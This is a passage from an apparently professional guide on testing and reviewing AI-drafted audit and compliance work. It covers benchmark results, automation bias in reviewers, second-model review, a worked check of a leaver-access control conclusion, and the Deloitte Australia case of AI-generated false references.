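The agents' median times were 7 to 12 minutes, depending on the kind of workpaper, compared with auditors' estimates of 2 to 12 hours. The estimates leave out senior review and error correction. Agents also recorded too much about how they found an answer and too little about what it meant, which slows review.

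Real clients could be harder than the benchmark's synthetic companies, whose records contain fewer errors and ambiguities than usual. Huang and colleagues also warn that a workpaper may pass the selected checks and still contain errors they don't cover. Most of the researchers worked at Modus Audit, an audit software company, though their conclusion that the output still needs professional review is not especially favorable to such products.

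Small models do worse on compliance work than larger ones. *ReCon* (2026) tested eight small models as the lead auditor of an information security system, judging 93 controls from the ISO/IEC 27002 standard against policy evidence. The best, Granite 4.1 8B, had a balanced accuracy of 75%, where guessing would give 50%. Four of the eight scored below 60%. Assessors may have to use a model of this size if a client forbids sending documents to an outside provider, and they shouldn't assume that a larger model's test results apply to it.

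Older experiments are useful mainly for their lessons about testing. In *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 financial statements with one planted error each. It flagged every statement as faulty, but it succeeded at every stage of the audit, from finding the error to citing the accounting standard and correcting the table, in only 4.1% of cases. A test that stopped at detection would have made the tool look ready for use. None of these studies measures how often a leading current model wrongly classifies a control as operating effectively, so a firm that wants that figure has to measure it itself.

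### When the experts disagree

To test a tool's judgement, a firm needs reference answers from people, who don't always agree. Bhaladhare compared the thesis tool with two assessors: a graduate student with experience of security audits and a compliance professional. All three scored 30 controls at each of three invented organisations. The tool came within half a point of the assessors' average on 73 of the 90 controls (81.1%). The two assessors gave the same score on 65 (72.2%).

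These figures measure different things, so they don't show that the tool agrees with experts more often than experts agree with each other. If one assessor gives a 2 and the other a 3, they count as disagreeing, but the tool is compared with their average of 2.5 and counts as agreeing if it gives either score. This happened on 23 controls. A fair comparison would measure how often the tool gave exactly the same score as each assessor.

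The assessors also received every file, while the person running the tool failed to upload relevant evidence for seven controls. For the third organisation, the thesis reports that the tool gave 29 scores of 4 and one of 5, but elsewhere it lists several scores of 1. The 81.1% is therefore a rough figure.

Individual disagreements are more informative. For two controls at the first organisation, the only evidence was a verbal claim, and both assessors gave a 3 while the tool gave a 1. A financial auditor might well prefer the lower score, because inquiry alone is not enough under the PCAOB's evidence standard. At the second organisation, Bhaladhare deliberately submitted the wrong type of document for a privacy control, and the tool gave a 3 where both assessors gave a 2. Closer agreement with the assessors would have improved the tool's scoring of the wrong document, but it might also have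 given too much credit to verbal claims.

Agreement with experts can show that a tool reproduces their judgement, but not that the judgement is correct. Some agreement also happens by chance, especially if most controls receive the same rating. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

where *p*<sub>o</sub> is the observed rate of agreement and *p*<sub>e</sub> the rate expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two researchers in Saha and Shukla's study reached 0.76 for one organisation and 0.71 for the other before they settled their differences. Most of those differences were about whether a policy covered a control fully or only partly, and the better models also made many of their errors there. Some of those errors may be answers that one of the experts would originally have given.

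A firm can allow for disagreement among experts by keeping their separate answers. If the experts agree and another expert can find no mistake in their reasoning, the tool should give the same answer. If they still disagree after discussion, the right result may be for the tool to refer the question to a person.

### Monitoring and recertification

A certificate describes the tool as the firm tested it. The FRC suggests recertifying the tool if an update materially changes its performance, if auditors want to use it for something materially different, if problems appear, if standards or policies change, or after a certain time. Suppliers may update their models, so the firm needs to track those updates and control when they reach its teams. Teams also need to record the version they used, or the firm won't know which files a faulty update affected.

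Changing the prompt or another component can matter as much as changing the model. In *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, a model found all 48 faults with either of two prompts, but its results on clean cases differed between the prompts by more than chance would explain. Saha and Shukla measured an F1 of 50.5% for the first organisation when they gave a model the policies without first retrieving the relevant passages. The same model reached 88.5% with retrieval and a separate step for judging coverage.

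After the tool changes, the firm can rerun the old test cases and compare the results case by case. The old and new versions might each miss five of 100 failed controls, but if the new version misses a different five, staff will have been trained to watch for the wrong weaknesses. The firm should also add new cases each time, because months of refining prompts against the same 100 cases will make the tool look better than it is.

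The FRC suggests that, between certifications, firms monitor the quality and consistency of the tool's output, patterns of failure and unexpected behaviour. Counting reviewers' corrections is an easy way to start, but the number may fall because the tool has improved or because reviewers are paying less attention. To find out which, the firm can have someone redo a random selection of items each quarter without seeing the tool's answers.

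## Why reviewers miss errors in AI drafts

A firm tests its AI tool without a reviewer, but in an engagement a person reads each draft before it goes into the file. The number of errors left in the file depends on how often the tool is wrong and what share of its errors the reviewer catches. Firms can measure the tool's error rate on a test set, but the reviewer's catch rate is harder to measure and may fall as the tool gets better.

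### How a careful reader misses an error

Suppose an AI tool drafts a conclusion on the control over changes to suppliers' bank details. According to the draft, one of the 25 sampled changes has no record of a confirmation call because the clerk was on leave, and the control was effective. In fact, three changes lack a call, but the tool misread the phone records for two of them. Nothing in the draft points to those two, so the reviewer can find them only by opening the records.

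Automation bias makes reviewers less likely to find errors that the draft missed. The reviewer's job includes looking for missing calls, but the tool seems to have checked for them already, so the reviewer checks the one listed deviation and leaves the other 24 records unopened. People may also accept a machine's answer even after seeing evidence against it. A reviewer who notices an unfamiliar phone number in one record may assume there was a reason the tool accepted it.

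Anchoring occurs when a first answer influences later judgement, even when the reader tries to think independently. A reviewer who has read that the clerk was on leave asks whether leave could explain a missing call, and it could. Someone who started from the phone records would have found three missing calls and might have looked for a wider cause. Anchoring also affects ratings. A reviewer who starts from "minor" may move only to "moderate" where a colleague with no draft would have chosen "serious".

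Rare errors are hard to find because reviewers learn from experience not to expect them. If 2% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer has a 36% chance of reading 50 correct drafts in a row (0.98<sup>50</sup>). The reviewer then reasonably expects the next draft to be right and stops searching sooner. Missed errors strengthen this expectation because the reviewer counts those drafts as correct too. A reviewer who catches only 30% of the errors has a 74% chance of noticing none in 50 drafts, and will think the tool is more accurate than it is.

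Time pressure affects checking more than reading. It may take five minutes to read the draft and an hour to compare 25 changes with the phone records. A reviewer with a deadline can skip most of that hour, and the signed workpaper will look the same. AI may increase the pressure by producing drafts faster than people can check them. If 40 drafts arrive in an eight-hour day, the reviewer has 12 minutes for each.

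### Experiments with auditors

*Auditor Automation Usage and Professional Skepticism* (Peters, 2022) is the most direct test of automation bias in auditing. Auditors relied on the same work from either an automated tool or a member of the audit team, and they were less sceptical when it came from the tool. Peters also tested whether using automation made auditors less vigilant in their next task, and found no evidence that it did.

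Reviewers may miss errors partly because they didn't do the work themselves. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Audit Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues presented auditors with a red flag for fraud from a data test they had either developed or inherited. Of those who developed the test, 54% said more work was needed and took the matter to their supervisor or the company's management, compared with 26% of those who inherited it, according to AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. The researchers attribute the difference to a weaker sense of ownership among those who inherited the test. The test didn't use AI, but someone reviewing an AI draft is in a similar position because they chose neither the evidence nor the steps.

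The tool's reputation can also matter. Accounting Today's *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment* describes an experiment in which auditors' judgements depended on how sophisticated they believed a data analytic tool to be, in a setting where the conclusion suited the client. The researchers call this a halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality spreads to others. A firm that tells staff its new platform is highly advanced may therefore weaken their review of its output.

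In *The effects of work division and technology on auditor engagement and performance*, however, accounting students did significantly worse and were less engaged when they divided the work with a colleague than when they divided it with a technological tool or did it all themselves. Dividing a task isn't the same as reviewing a finished draft, and the students stood in for inexperienced auditors. Still, the result suggests that people can pay too little attention when they work with other people, so human-only review is not a perfect standard.

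### Reviewing drafts from generative AI

There is little evidence on how practising auditors review generative AI drafts. In *How Does Generative AI Automation Affect Auditors' Motivation and Judgment Quality?*, Holmstrom and Peters propose two closely related experiments. Auditors would either complete a task on a bank's loan losses themselves or prompt a model to do it. The first experiment would measure junior auditors' motivation, and the second how well more senior auditors judge a later task. They predict that handing over the work will reduce both. Peters looked for a spillover of this general kind and did not find one, so the prediction could well fail.

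Recent work outside audit firms offers more direct evidence. In *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, Bedard (2026) registered a trial by researchers at Boston University and the consultancy BCG. Managers in finance or human resources reviewed documents, such as budgets or job descriptions, that contained planted errors. Depending on their group, they were told that the drafts came from an AI tool, a human employee they supervised, or "ALEX-3, an AI employee". The drafts and errors were the same in all three groups.

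Managers found 18% fewer errors when a trial presented the AI as an employee, according to BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026). The managers' own accountability for errors fell by 9 percentage points, and the accountability they assigned to the AI rose by 8. Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, adds that they were more likely to ask a colleague to review the work as well. BCG says the study included more than 1,200 managers, but the registration expected only about 790 usable responses, so the 18% may be based on fewer people.

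This result matters for audit because vendors and firms now describe their tools as agents that take on tasks. Naming an agent in a workpaper's "prepared by" box could have the same effect as "ALEX-3", making the reviewer feel that someone else has already taken responsibility. Naming the tool and the person who ran it would avoid this.

Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, studied a task closer to an audit of an AI developer. They asked 71 university students to look for failures in an AI shopping assistant for 12 minutes with AI help and 12 without. The help included suggestions for what to try, a detector that labelled possible failures, and a drafting tool for the reports. Students submitted 160 reports when the drafting tool was available and left 150 of them unedited. One participant said of working with AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking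 about it".

The students also entered the same type of failure as the detector in 264 of the 275 exchanges it flagged (96%), and the same severity in 222 (81%). But they counted only 51 of all 310 exchanges as successful attacks, which suggests that they often rejected the detector's verdict but left its label in place. Nobody independently judged which exchanges were real failures, so the study can't show how many errors the students let through.

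Six students also described anchoring when they searched for failures, including one who began writing prompts in the AI's style after using a few of its prompts. But AI help also raised the average number of attack strategies per student from 2.5 to 3.3. Park and colleagues distinguish between help that gives people material to think about and help that does part of the thinking for them. Students still had to decide which of the suggested attacks to pursue, but with the drafted reports they had only to accept or change a finished text.

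### When auditors trust AI too little

Auditors can also err by discounting advice because it comes from a computer, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) found that auditors proposed smaller corrections to management's estimates when the contrary evidence came from their firm's AI system instead of a human specialist.

An earlier working paper on the experiment, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the case given to 170 senior staff from the four largest audit firms, who had about four years' experience on average. They examined a fictional bank's allowance for loan losses, the amount it sets aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. Their firm's evidence suggested that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million. The bank's managers had used only the two most aggressive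 of three property price indices, and preferred to make no changes.

When management had used a highly structured method, auditors proposed an average correction of $19.8 million if their evidence came from human specialists, but $11.2 million, or 43% less, if identical evidence came from the AI system. When management had relied more on the judgement of its loan officers, the averages were $22.1 million with the specialists' evidence and $19.9 million with the AI's, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So the auditors gave the AI's evidence less weight mainly when management's figure looked objective.

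The interaction between the source of the evidence and management's method is less certain than these averages suggest. The researchers excluded 29 people who had answered questions about the case incorrectly, and with all 199 responses included, the interaction was no longer statistically significant. Only 4% of the participants had used AI on an audit, so auditors who now use it every week may react differently. The findings also may not apply to language models that write conclusions, because the system in the study graded loans.

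Professional pride may also contribute. Gies College of Business (2026), at the University of Illinois, describes two experiments on auditors who receive AI-supported advice from specialists. The researchers theorize that the advice can make auditors feel their own skills are losing value, and that auditors discount the advice to protect themselves. The experiments tested whether a short self-affirmation exercise would help. In an article for the Illinois CPA Society (2026), the researchers say that some resistance to AI comes from this discomfort rather than from distrust of the output, though they share the usual concerns about bias, security and oversight.

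Overtrust and undertrust in AI can both lead auditors to a conclusion that is too favourable to the client. In Peters's experiment, accepting the tool's work saved effort. In the loan loss case, accepting the AI's evidence meant asking the client to reduce its reported earnings. Auditors may trust a tool more readily when its output lets them finish than when it would lead to an argument with the client. If so, they will accept a draft that wrongly calls a control effective and explain away one that correctly calls it ineffective. Telling staff to trust AI less would help with the first mistake but make the second worse.

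Adding a person to an AI system does not always improve the result. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses occurred in tasks that involved making a decision, while results were better in tasks that involved creating content. Combinations also gained when the people alone were better than the AI, and lost when the AI alone was better. The experiments dated from before mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about today's models, but the pattern is relevant to review, which mostly involves deciding whether to accept something.

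A later result on fraud risks fits that pattern. CPA Practice Advisor's *Auditors Once Feared AI Would Take Their Jobs* reports that novice auditors with generative AI identified more relevant fraud risks than experienced auditors without it, and that experienced auditors with AI did best. Listing risks is closer to creating content than to judging a finished answer. An auditor can quickly dismiss a poor suggestion, whereas a wrong conclusion can end up in the report.

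### Fewer errors, weaker review

Suppose a firm's tool drafts 400 conclusions and 5% are wrong. Reviewers catch 60% of the wrong ones. The firm then buys a better tool that is wrong in only 2% of drafts, but reviewers see so few errors that they relax and catch only 30%. These rates are invented, and the number of undetected errors is

undetected errors = *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*)

where *N* is the number of drafts, *e* the error rate and *c* the catch rate.

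| | Old tool | Better tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drafts | 20 | 8 |
| Errors caught | 12 | 2.4 |
| Errors left in the files | 8 | 5.6 |
| Drafts read per error caught | 33 | 167 |

The better tool makes 60% fewer errors, but the number left in the files falls by only 30%, from 8 to an average of 5.6. If reviewers had kept catching 60% of errors, only 3.2 would have remained, so the firm gets half of the expected improvement.

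A smaller improvement in the tool could leave the firm worse off. At an error rate of 3%, there would be 12 wrong drafts, and reviewers who caught 30% of them would leave 8.4 errors, more than with the old tool. At 2%, there would be only eight wrong drafts, so even if reviewers caught none of them, the files would contain no more errors than before.

A firm may be tempted to drop the review when people have to read 167 drafts to catch one error. At half an hour per draft, catching each error takes about 83 hours. But this calculation gives every error the same weight. Improvements to the tool may remove the crude mistakes first and leave those that look most like sound work, which would also help explain the lower catch rate. One of the remaining errors could involve a failed control over every payment the company makes.

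The tool makes 60% fewer errors, but reviewers' corrections fall by 80%, from 12 to 2.4, because reviewers also catch a smaller share of the errors. A firm that counts corrections without estimating that share will therefore overstate the improvement.

### Remedies for weak review

The obvious way to counter anchoring is to ask reviewers to reach their own view before they see the draft. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think about a problem instead of accepting an answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) draws on 2021 work by Buçinca and colleagues, who studied cognitive forcing as a way to reduce overreliance and examined its costs. The paper does not assume that the method works equally well in accounting. Compulsory checks can use up scarce time or become a formality. They can also make people more attached to a mistaken first view, so a reviewer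 who has written "effective" may resist a draft's correct conclusion to the contrary.

Getting reviewers to argue against what they read has more direct support in auditing. When Peters put some auditors in a "counterarguing mindset", automation did less harm to their scepticism. In the experiment on sophisticated tools, the halo effect disappeared when a supervisor expressed concern that auditors had been paying too little attention to signs of misstatement. Both remedies are inexpensive and require no change to the software. But a single experiment can't show whether a warning still works after a reviewer has heard it many times.

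The firm can estimate the catch rate by planting errors, also called seeded errors, in copies of ordinary drafts. If reviewers find six of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 30%. If they also find three real errors in the same period, the best estimate is that there were ten real errors (3 ÷ 0.30) and that seven got through. This assumes that real errors are as easy to find as planted ones. Even then, the estimate is rough, because with only 20 planted errors the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Between about three and 22 real errors would then have got through.

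Planting errors might also improve the review, because it makes errors less rare and gives people feedback on what they missed. The BCG trial used planted errors only to measure performance, so it offers no evidence on whether they improve review. A firm that tries this would need to keep the altered drafts out of its real audit files so that no planted error is left in them.

Explanations are less helpful than they appear. Research by Bansal and colleagues, also cited in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, shows that they can change how much people rely on AI without improving the combined performance. An explanation may simply persuade people, or it may put them off. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, found that a less specific explanation led auditors to think less about the evidence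 and to make judgements that suggested algorithm aversion. An explanation is useful to a reviewer when it gives details they can check. "The model used a 4% lower property value because two recent appraisals were out of date" does this, but "The model assessed the loans as risky" gives an auditor little to work with.

Labels that show the tool's confidence could help reviewers focus their limited attention on the drafts most likely to be wrong. The labels must be well calibrated, so that about 90% of the drafts labelled "90% sure" are right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* warns that the probability a model assigns to its words is not the probability that an accounting conclusion is correct. A model can assign a very high probability to the next word even when the sentence is false.

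Suppose 20 of the 400 drafts are wrong, and reviewers who treat all drafts alike catch 60% of the wrong ones and miss eight. A tool then labels 300 drafts "high confidence" and 100 "low confidence". Reviewers skim the first group and catch 30% of its wrong drafts, but study the second group and catch 80%. If six of the wrong drafts have the high-confidence label, reviewers miss seven in total. If 12 have it, they miss ten. The labels help only if fewer than eight of the wrong drafts are labeled high confidence, and a firm can check this in testing before it shows the labels to anyone.

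Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, found that a high but imperfect accuracy rate increased people's reliance on an algorithm less than on a human adviser, and that the gap was wider for financial reporting decisions than for operating ones. Their explanation is that people punish algorithms more than humans for mistakes. Gies College of Business (2025) reports that reliance also depends partly on how a firm describes an AI's ability to adapt. An honest statement that a tool is right 95% of the time may therefore lead some auditors to ignore the tool and others to stop checking its work.

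Rotating reviewers between clients or types of work might reduce boredom and bring a fresh eye, but this is mostly untested in AI review. A new reviewer takes over work that someone else set up, and in the experiment on inherited data tests, auditors in that position were less than half as likely to pursue a fraud warning. The new reviewer also knows less about the client, so may miss an unusual payment that a colleague would recognise at once. A firm that rotates reviewers to keep them alert should compare the share of planted errors they catch before and after rotation.

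### A second model as reviewer

A second model can check drafts without getting tired or facing a deadline, and it can read every record behind every draft. The FRC suggests having one model review another's work, because models differ in their capabilities and biases and an independent review may find problems the first model missed. The system can use that review to improve the draft, reject it or refer it to a person. Early review also helps, because the system doesn't have to repeat all the later steps to fix an error found at the first.

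Using one model to check another helps less if both make the same mistakes. Some practitioners interviewed by Park and colleagues worried that a model used to audit another might reproduce its own blind spots and preferences. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, supports this worry with evidence from general tests of more than 350 models. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models chose their wrong answers at random on questions with four options, the figure would be about 33%.

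Models from the same provider or with the same architecture shared more errors, so choosing a reviewing model from a different provider should help. But larger, more accurate models also tended to make the same errors, even when they came from different providers. A firm that pairs two of the best models may therefore get less independence than it expects. These were general tests that did not use audit files, and a firm would have to measure for itself how much the errors overlap on a particular kind of workpaper.

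A second model is less useful as a check if it shares the old tool's weaknesses. Suppose it catches 70% of the errors in a varied test set. If it did equally well on the old tool's 20 wrong drafts, it would miss six, and human reviewers who caught 60% of those would miss 2.4. But if it shares many of the old tool's weaknesses and catches only 40%, it would miss 12, and the reviewers would miss 4.8. That is still fewer than the eight they would miss without the second model.

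The gain disappears if reviewers relax because the second model has approved a draft. If their catch rate fell to 30%, 8.4 of the 12 errors would survive, slightly more than with no second model. Firms can limit this by showing reviewers the second model's specific objections but not marking the drafts it passed as "approved". They should also test the two models and the human reviewers together, since the separate catch rates aren't enough to predict how many errors will remain in the file.

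## Checking a draft conclusion before accepting it

Close reading will reveal contradictions, bad arithmetic and claims that clash with what a reviewer already knows. Most other errors come to light only when someone opens the records behind the draft. Suppose a company's policy is to remove leavers' access to its systems within 24 hours, and the assessor can tolerate a deviation rate of up to 10%. An AI tool has tested a random sample of 25 from the personnel department's list of 300 leavers and drafted this conclusion:

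> The company removed access on time for 25 of 25 sampled leavers. The control was effective for all leavers during 2025.

The system log shows that the company disabled one of the 25 accounts three days late, and the list omits 40 contractors who also left. Nobody could find either error by rereading the draft, because its two sentences agree with each other and a sample of 25 with no deviations does put the upper limit on the deviation rate at 8.8%, within the 10% allowed.

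### Published criteria for the review

The FRC asks reviewers to check whether an AI tool's output is appropriate for its intended use, complete, accurate, internally consistent, and consistent with their understanding of the organisation. The leaver draft is internally consistent, and it will match the expectations of anyone who thinks the IT department is well run, but its accuracy and completeness depend on records outside the draft. The FRC leaves the extent of the review to professional judgement. The firm considers what risk remains after its other precautions, how far a review could reduce that risk, and how much an unnoticed error would harm the audit.

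The PCI Security Standards Council gives more concrete steps for payment card assessments. Before issuing a final report, the assessor company should compare AI-generated content with the raw assessment data and check that summaries and suggested wording are accurate and complete, and that the text follows the council's reporting template. It should also compare AI results with manual assessments and update its tools when the standards change.

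The council also says that a qualified person who did not code or develop the tool should validate the accuracy of its output. For workpapers, the checker's expertise has to match the content, so a network engineer would verify a network diagram drawn by AI. If a tool transcribes or summarises an interview, the assessor should confirm the result with everyone who took part. An administrator who was interviewed could then point out, for example, that the tool had changed "we usually check" to "we check".

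These steps mostly compare a draft with evidence the team has already collected. They would probably catch the late account, because the log is in the file, but could easily miss the contractors, who appear nowhere in the file. The council also keeps quality assurance of AI output separate from that of the final report. This is sensible, because a report can fill every field of its template correctly and still repeat a false test result.

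### Eight checks in order

Neither the FRC nor the council sets an order for the work, so the order below follows the way errors spread. A mistake about scope leads to the wrong population, tests on the wrong population support the wrong conclusion, and a missed deviation changes what the assessor can properly write. A reviewer who starts with the wording may spend time improving a sentence they later have to delete.

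| Check | Error it catches | Evidence that someone did it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope and criteria | The draft covers the wrong people, period or rule | The signed scope and the policy in force, with the relevant clauses marked |
| Complete population | The list lacks items that the conclusion covers | A comparison with an independent record, and an explanation of each difference |
| Cited source exists | The tool invented a document, quotation or log entry | A copy of each source, or its exact location |
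| Source supports the claim | A real source contradicts the claim or supports only part of it | The passage copied beside the claim |
| Tests re-performed | The tool misread a record or applied the wrong test | The reviewer's own result for each item, with the record used |
| Contrary evidence sought | The draft relies only on favourable evidence | A list of searches, including those that found nothing |
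| Deviations evaluated | The draft overlooks, miscounts or excuses a failure | The cause, the person who confirmed it, and the recalculated limit |
| Wording no stronger than the evidence | The conclusion claims more certainty or coverage than the tests allow | The old and new wording, with the reason for each change |

The evidence in the last column lets another person repeat the check, which a tick beside "reviewed" does not.

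The checks of scope, population, support for claims, re-performance and deviations require original records, because the tool's copies may contain the error. If a tool misreads a date and puts it in a table, a reviewer who compares the draft with that table will find that they match, even though both are wrong. Contrary evidence may be in records that nobody uploaded. A library catalogue, court database or file index is often enough to confirm that a source exists. The wording check uses the results of the other seven checks.

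A reviewer can re-perform a sample of routine tests and test completeness by tracing a sample of items from an independent record back to the list being tested. But the reviewer should read the whole scope, evaluate every known deviation and check every sentence of the conclusion. Sampling is also a poor way to check whether citations exist. iAfrica's *South Africa Joins Growing List of Governments Embarrassed by AI Hallucinations* reports that researchers found 26 incorrect footnotes among the 492 in a 2025 threat report from ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Someone who checked 20 of those footnotes at random would have had about a one-in-three chance of finding no errors. A sample can show that a reference list is unreliable, but the reviewer then has to check the rest.

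Ordinary software can compare two lists of departed employees, search a source for an exact quotation, calculate the time between two log entries and recompute totals. The FRC's suggested rules for outputs include plausible ranges, which could catch an account disabled before its owner joined the company. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks Deloitte compensation over report errors*, which relays a Guardian investigation, describes a Deloitte report on merging universities that listed costs of $514 million and $145 million but gave their total as $399 million. A spreadsheet formula would have given the correct total of $659 million. Deloitte had disclosed using generative AI for research, summaries and proofreading, but the article does not show that AI caused the error.

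Software is less useful for interpreting evidence. A language model can suggest the passage most likely to support a claim, but a person should decide whether it does. Software also cannot determine from a log why an administrator acted late.

### The leaver draft, checked

**Scope and criteria.** The engagement letter covers everyone with access to the company's systems during 2025, including contractors. The policy allows 24 hours, weekends included, to remove a person's access after they leave. The reviewer notes both points. A tool could easily treat the limit as one working day, which would let someone who left on a Friday keep access until Monday.

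To check that the population is complete, the reviewer compares the personnel department's list with the building-pass records, because the department manages only employees. The records show that 340 people handed in their passes for good. All 300 people on the list are among them, and the other 40 are contractors. The contractors could not have been selected, so the sample provides no evidence about them. If the company closed every employee's account on time but no contractor's, the overall deviation rate would be 11.8% (40 of 340), above the tolerable rate.

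The reviewer checks that the sources cited in the draft exist. The draft cites 25 IT help desk tickets and an export of the system log, and the reviewer finds all of them in the file.

A reviewer checks whether the cited sources support the claim. Suppose a draft concludes that a company removed access on time, and cites both the tickets and the log. A ticket shows when an administrator marked the job as done, while the log shows when access ended. The times in the draft's results table match the tickets, so the conclusion is not yet supported, although every cited document is real.

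The reviewer re-performs the tests by comparing all 25 leaving times with the log. Access to 24 accounts ended within 24 hours. The remaining employee left at 5 p.m. on Thursday, June 12, so the deadline was 5 p.m. on Friday. An administrator closed the ticket at 10 a.m. on Friday, but the log shows that the account stayed open until 5 p.m. on Monday, three days past the deadline.

To look for evidence against the draft conclusion, the reviewer searches the incident reports for misuse of leavers' accounts and finds none. The login records show that nobody used the account that was closed late after Thursday. This limits the harm from the delay, but the control still failed for that account. The reviewer also asks the managers who hire contractors how IT learns that a contractor has left. They say they send an informal email, and nobody records when.

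The reviewer evaluates the one deviation in the sample of 25. The administrator explains that she sent the command to disable the account and closed the ticket without waiting for confirmation. The command failed, and she noticed on Monday. The same thing could have happened with any leaver's account, so the reviewer has no basis for calling the failure isolated. The deviation raises the upper limit on the deviation rate, at 90% confidence, from 8.8% to 14.7%. The company also produces a weekly report of open accounts belonging to former staff, but nobody has tested whether anyone acts on it, so the reviewer can't count it as a compensating control.

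**Wording no stronger than the evidence.** The reviewer replaces the draft with this:

> We tested whether the company removed leavers' access within 24 hours during 2025. We selected 25 people at random from a list of 300 employees who left, and compared their leaving times with the system log. The company removed access on time for 24 of them and three days late for one. At 90% confidence, the deviation rate for employees on the list could be as high as 14.7%, which exceeds the tolerable rate of 10%. The test does not support a conclusion that the control was effective for employees. The list omitted 40 contractors, whose access we have not tested, so we give no conclusion on leavers as a whole.

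The deviation rate in the sample is only 4%, and if that were also the true rate, a random sample of 25 would contain at least one deviation about 64% of the time. The result is consistent with both a control that meets the 10% standard and one that misses it, so the new version does not describe the control as ineffective.

More work could settle the matter. The log covers every account, so software could check all 300 employees against it, and the assessor would no longer need an estimate for them. Someone would have to establish the contractors' leaving dates from contracts or pass records and then test all 40. Suppose this work found 12 late removals among the employees and 9 among the contractors. The overall rate would be 6.2%, within the tolerable rate, but the rate for contractors would be 22.5%. An overall conclusion of "effective" would then hide a serious problem among the contractors,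 so the report should state the two rates separately.

### False references in a government report

In 2025, Deloitte Australia delivered a report to the Australian government that contained false references. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had commissioned Deloitte to examine whether the system behind automated penalties for welfare recipients worked as intended. The contract called the work an "independent assurance review", but it was consultancy, not a financial audit, and the department commissioned it through a panel for management advisory services. The contract was originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive.

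Deloitte (2025) explained the errors in a letter to Australia's finance department. Shortly before issuing the report, the team used generative AI to shorten an existing summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Deloitte described both tasks as related to publishing. It had trained the team to review AI output against source materials, but the team's review corrected some errors and missed others.

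The client missed them too. In an email dated July 1, three days before the date of the final report, an official listed 12 formatting problems, nine about broken links and three about page numbers (correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, 2025). The official even noticed a stray space in a web address, but did not question anywhere in the list whether the cited works existed.

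Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, found up to 20 errors in a Deloitte report for the Australian government, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story. His expertise let him recognise the first at once. The report attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford a book he had never heard of, apparently outside her field, and cited this nonexistent book in six footnotes. A reviewer with no legal training could also have found the error by searching the publisher's catalogue.

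A misquoted court case was potentially more serious, because the report dealt with whether the department was acting lawfully. A journalist told the department that the report quoted paragraphs 25 and 26 of a judge's orders, but that the orders had no such paragraphs and did not contain the quotation. Anyone who opened the orders could have seen this. In three places, the report also gave the case the citation of an unrelated migration case, so checking only that the citation existed would not have revealed the error.

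The dispute over an article by the welfare law scholar Terry Carney is harder to settle. Deloitte's report gave the wrong title for this real article and cited it to support building the system from separate modules. An academic objected that Carney argues against excessively restrictive conditions on welfare. Deloitte replied that the conflict was "largely academic", because modular design could make it easier to treat people individually. Even if that is true, Carney did not make the argument for modules, and the footnote should have cited him only for the problem that modules might solve.

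Deloitte's first corrections show the danger of looking for a source to fit an existing claim. On August 22, the day the department raised the problem, Deloitte proposed replacing the invented book with the same real book chapter in all six footnotes that cited it. The original footnotes had given several different page ranges, but the replacements gave none. Deloitte also proposed replacing a nonexistent article on social security with one about the office of Australia's information commissioner and a general article on regulation. In the same letter, it assured the department that the errors affected only the footnotes and reference list, five days before the journalist's questions about the court case arrived.

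Letters released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025) show that Deloitte's chief risk officer then directed an independent review. It led to corrections to the citations and to the summary of the court case in the body of the report. Deloitte maintained that its findings and recommendations had not changed. The web page for the department's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records a further corrected version on February 3, 2026, after the independent review.

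The unchanged recommendations may well be sound, because the team also analysed computer code and interviewed people. But if removing the false sources changed nothing, the recommendations were not based on those sources in the way a reader would assume. Rudge called the academic citations "tokens of legitimacy".

The department also had someone check the references one by one. Five footnotes gave the same wrong number for a report by the Commonwealth Ombudsman, but the checker flagged only three of them and marked the other two "accurate", which shows how hard it is to check references consistently by hand. Sources marked "accurate" had been confirmed to exist, but the checker's spreadsheet has no column for the claim each source was meant to support, and no other sign that anyone checked whether it did.

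The department asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, and a spokesperson later told CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000. iAfrica reports a refund of $290,000 out of $440,000, apparently mistaking the contract's value in US dollars for the refund. An assessor who relied on that article alone would have a real source for a false claim, but comparing it with the department's letter would reveal the mistake.

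### When checking costs more than the draft saves

Some of this work is necessary with or without AI. An assessor who writes the conclusion unaided still has to establish the population and investigate deviations. The extra cost of an AI draft comes from running the tool, checking work that a person would otherwise have done directly, and correcting the text. The net saving is

*S* = *H* − (*G* + *C* + *R*)

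where *H* is the time needed without AI, *G* the time spent preparing and running the tool, *C* the time spent checking and *R* the time spent correcting. The table gives invented times, in minutes, for the leaver test. It leaves out the population and deviation work, which takes the same time in every case.

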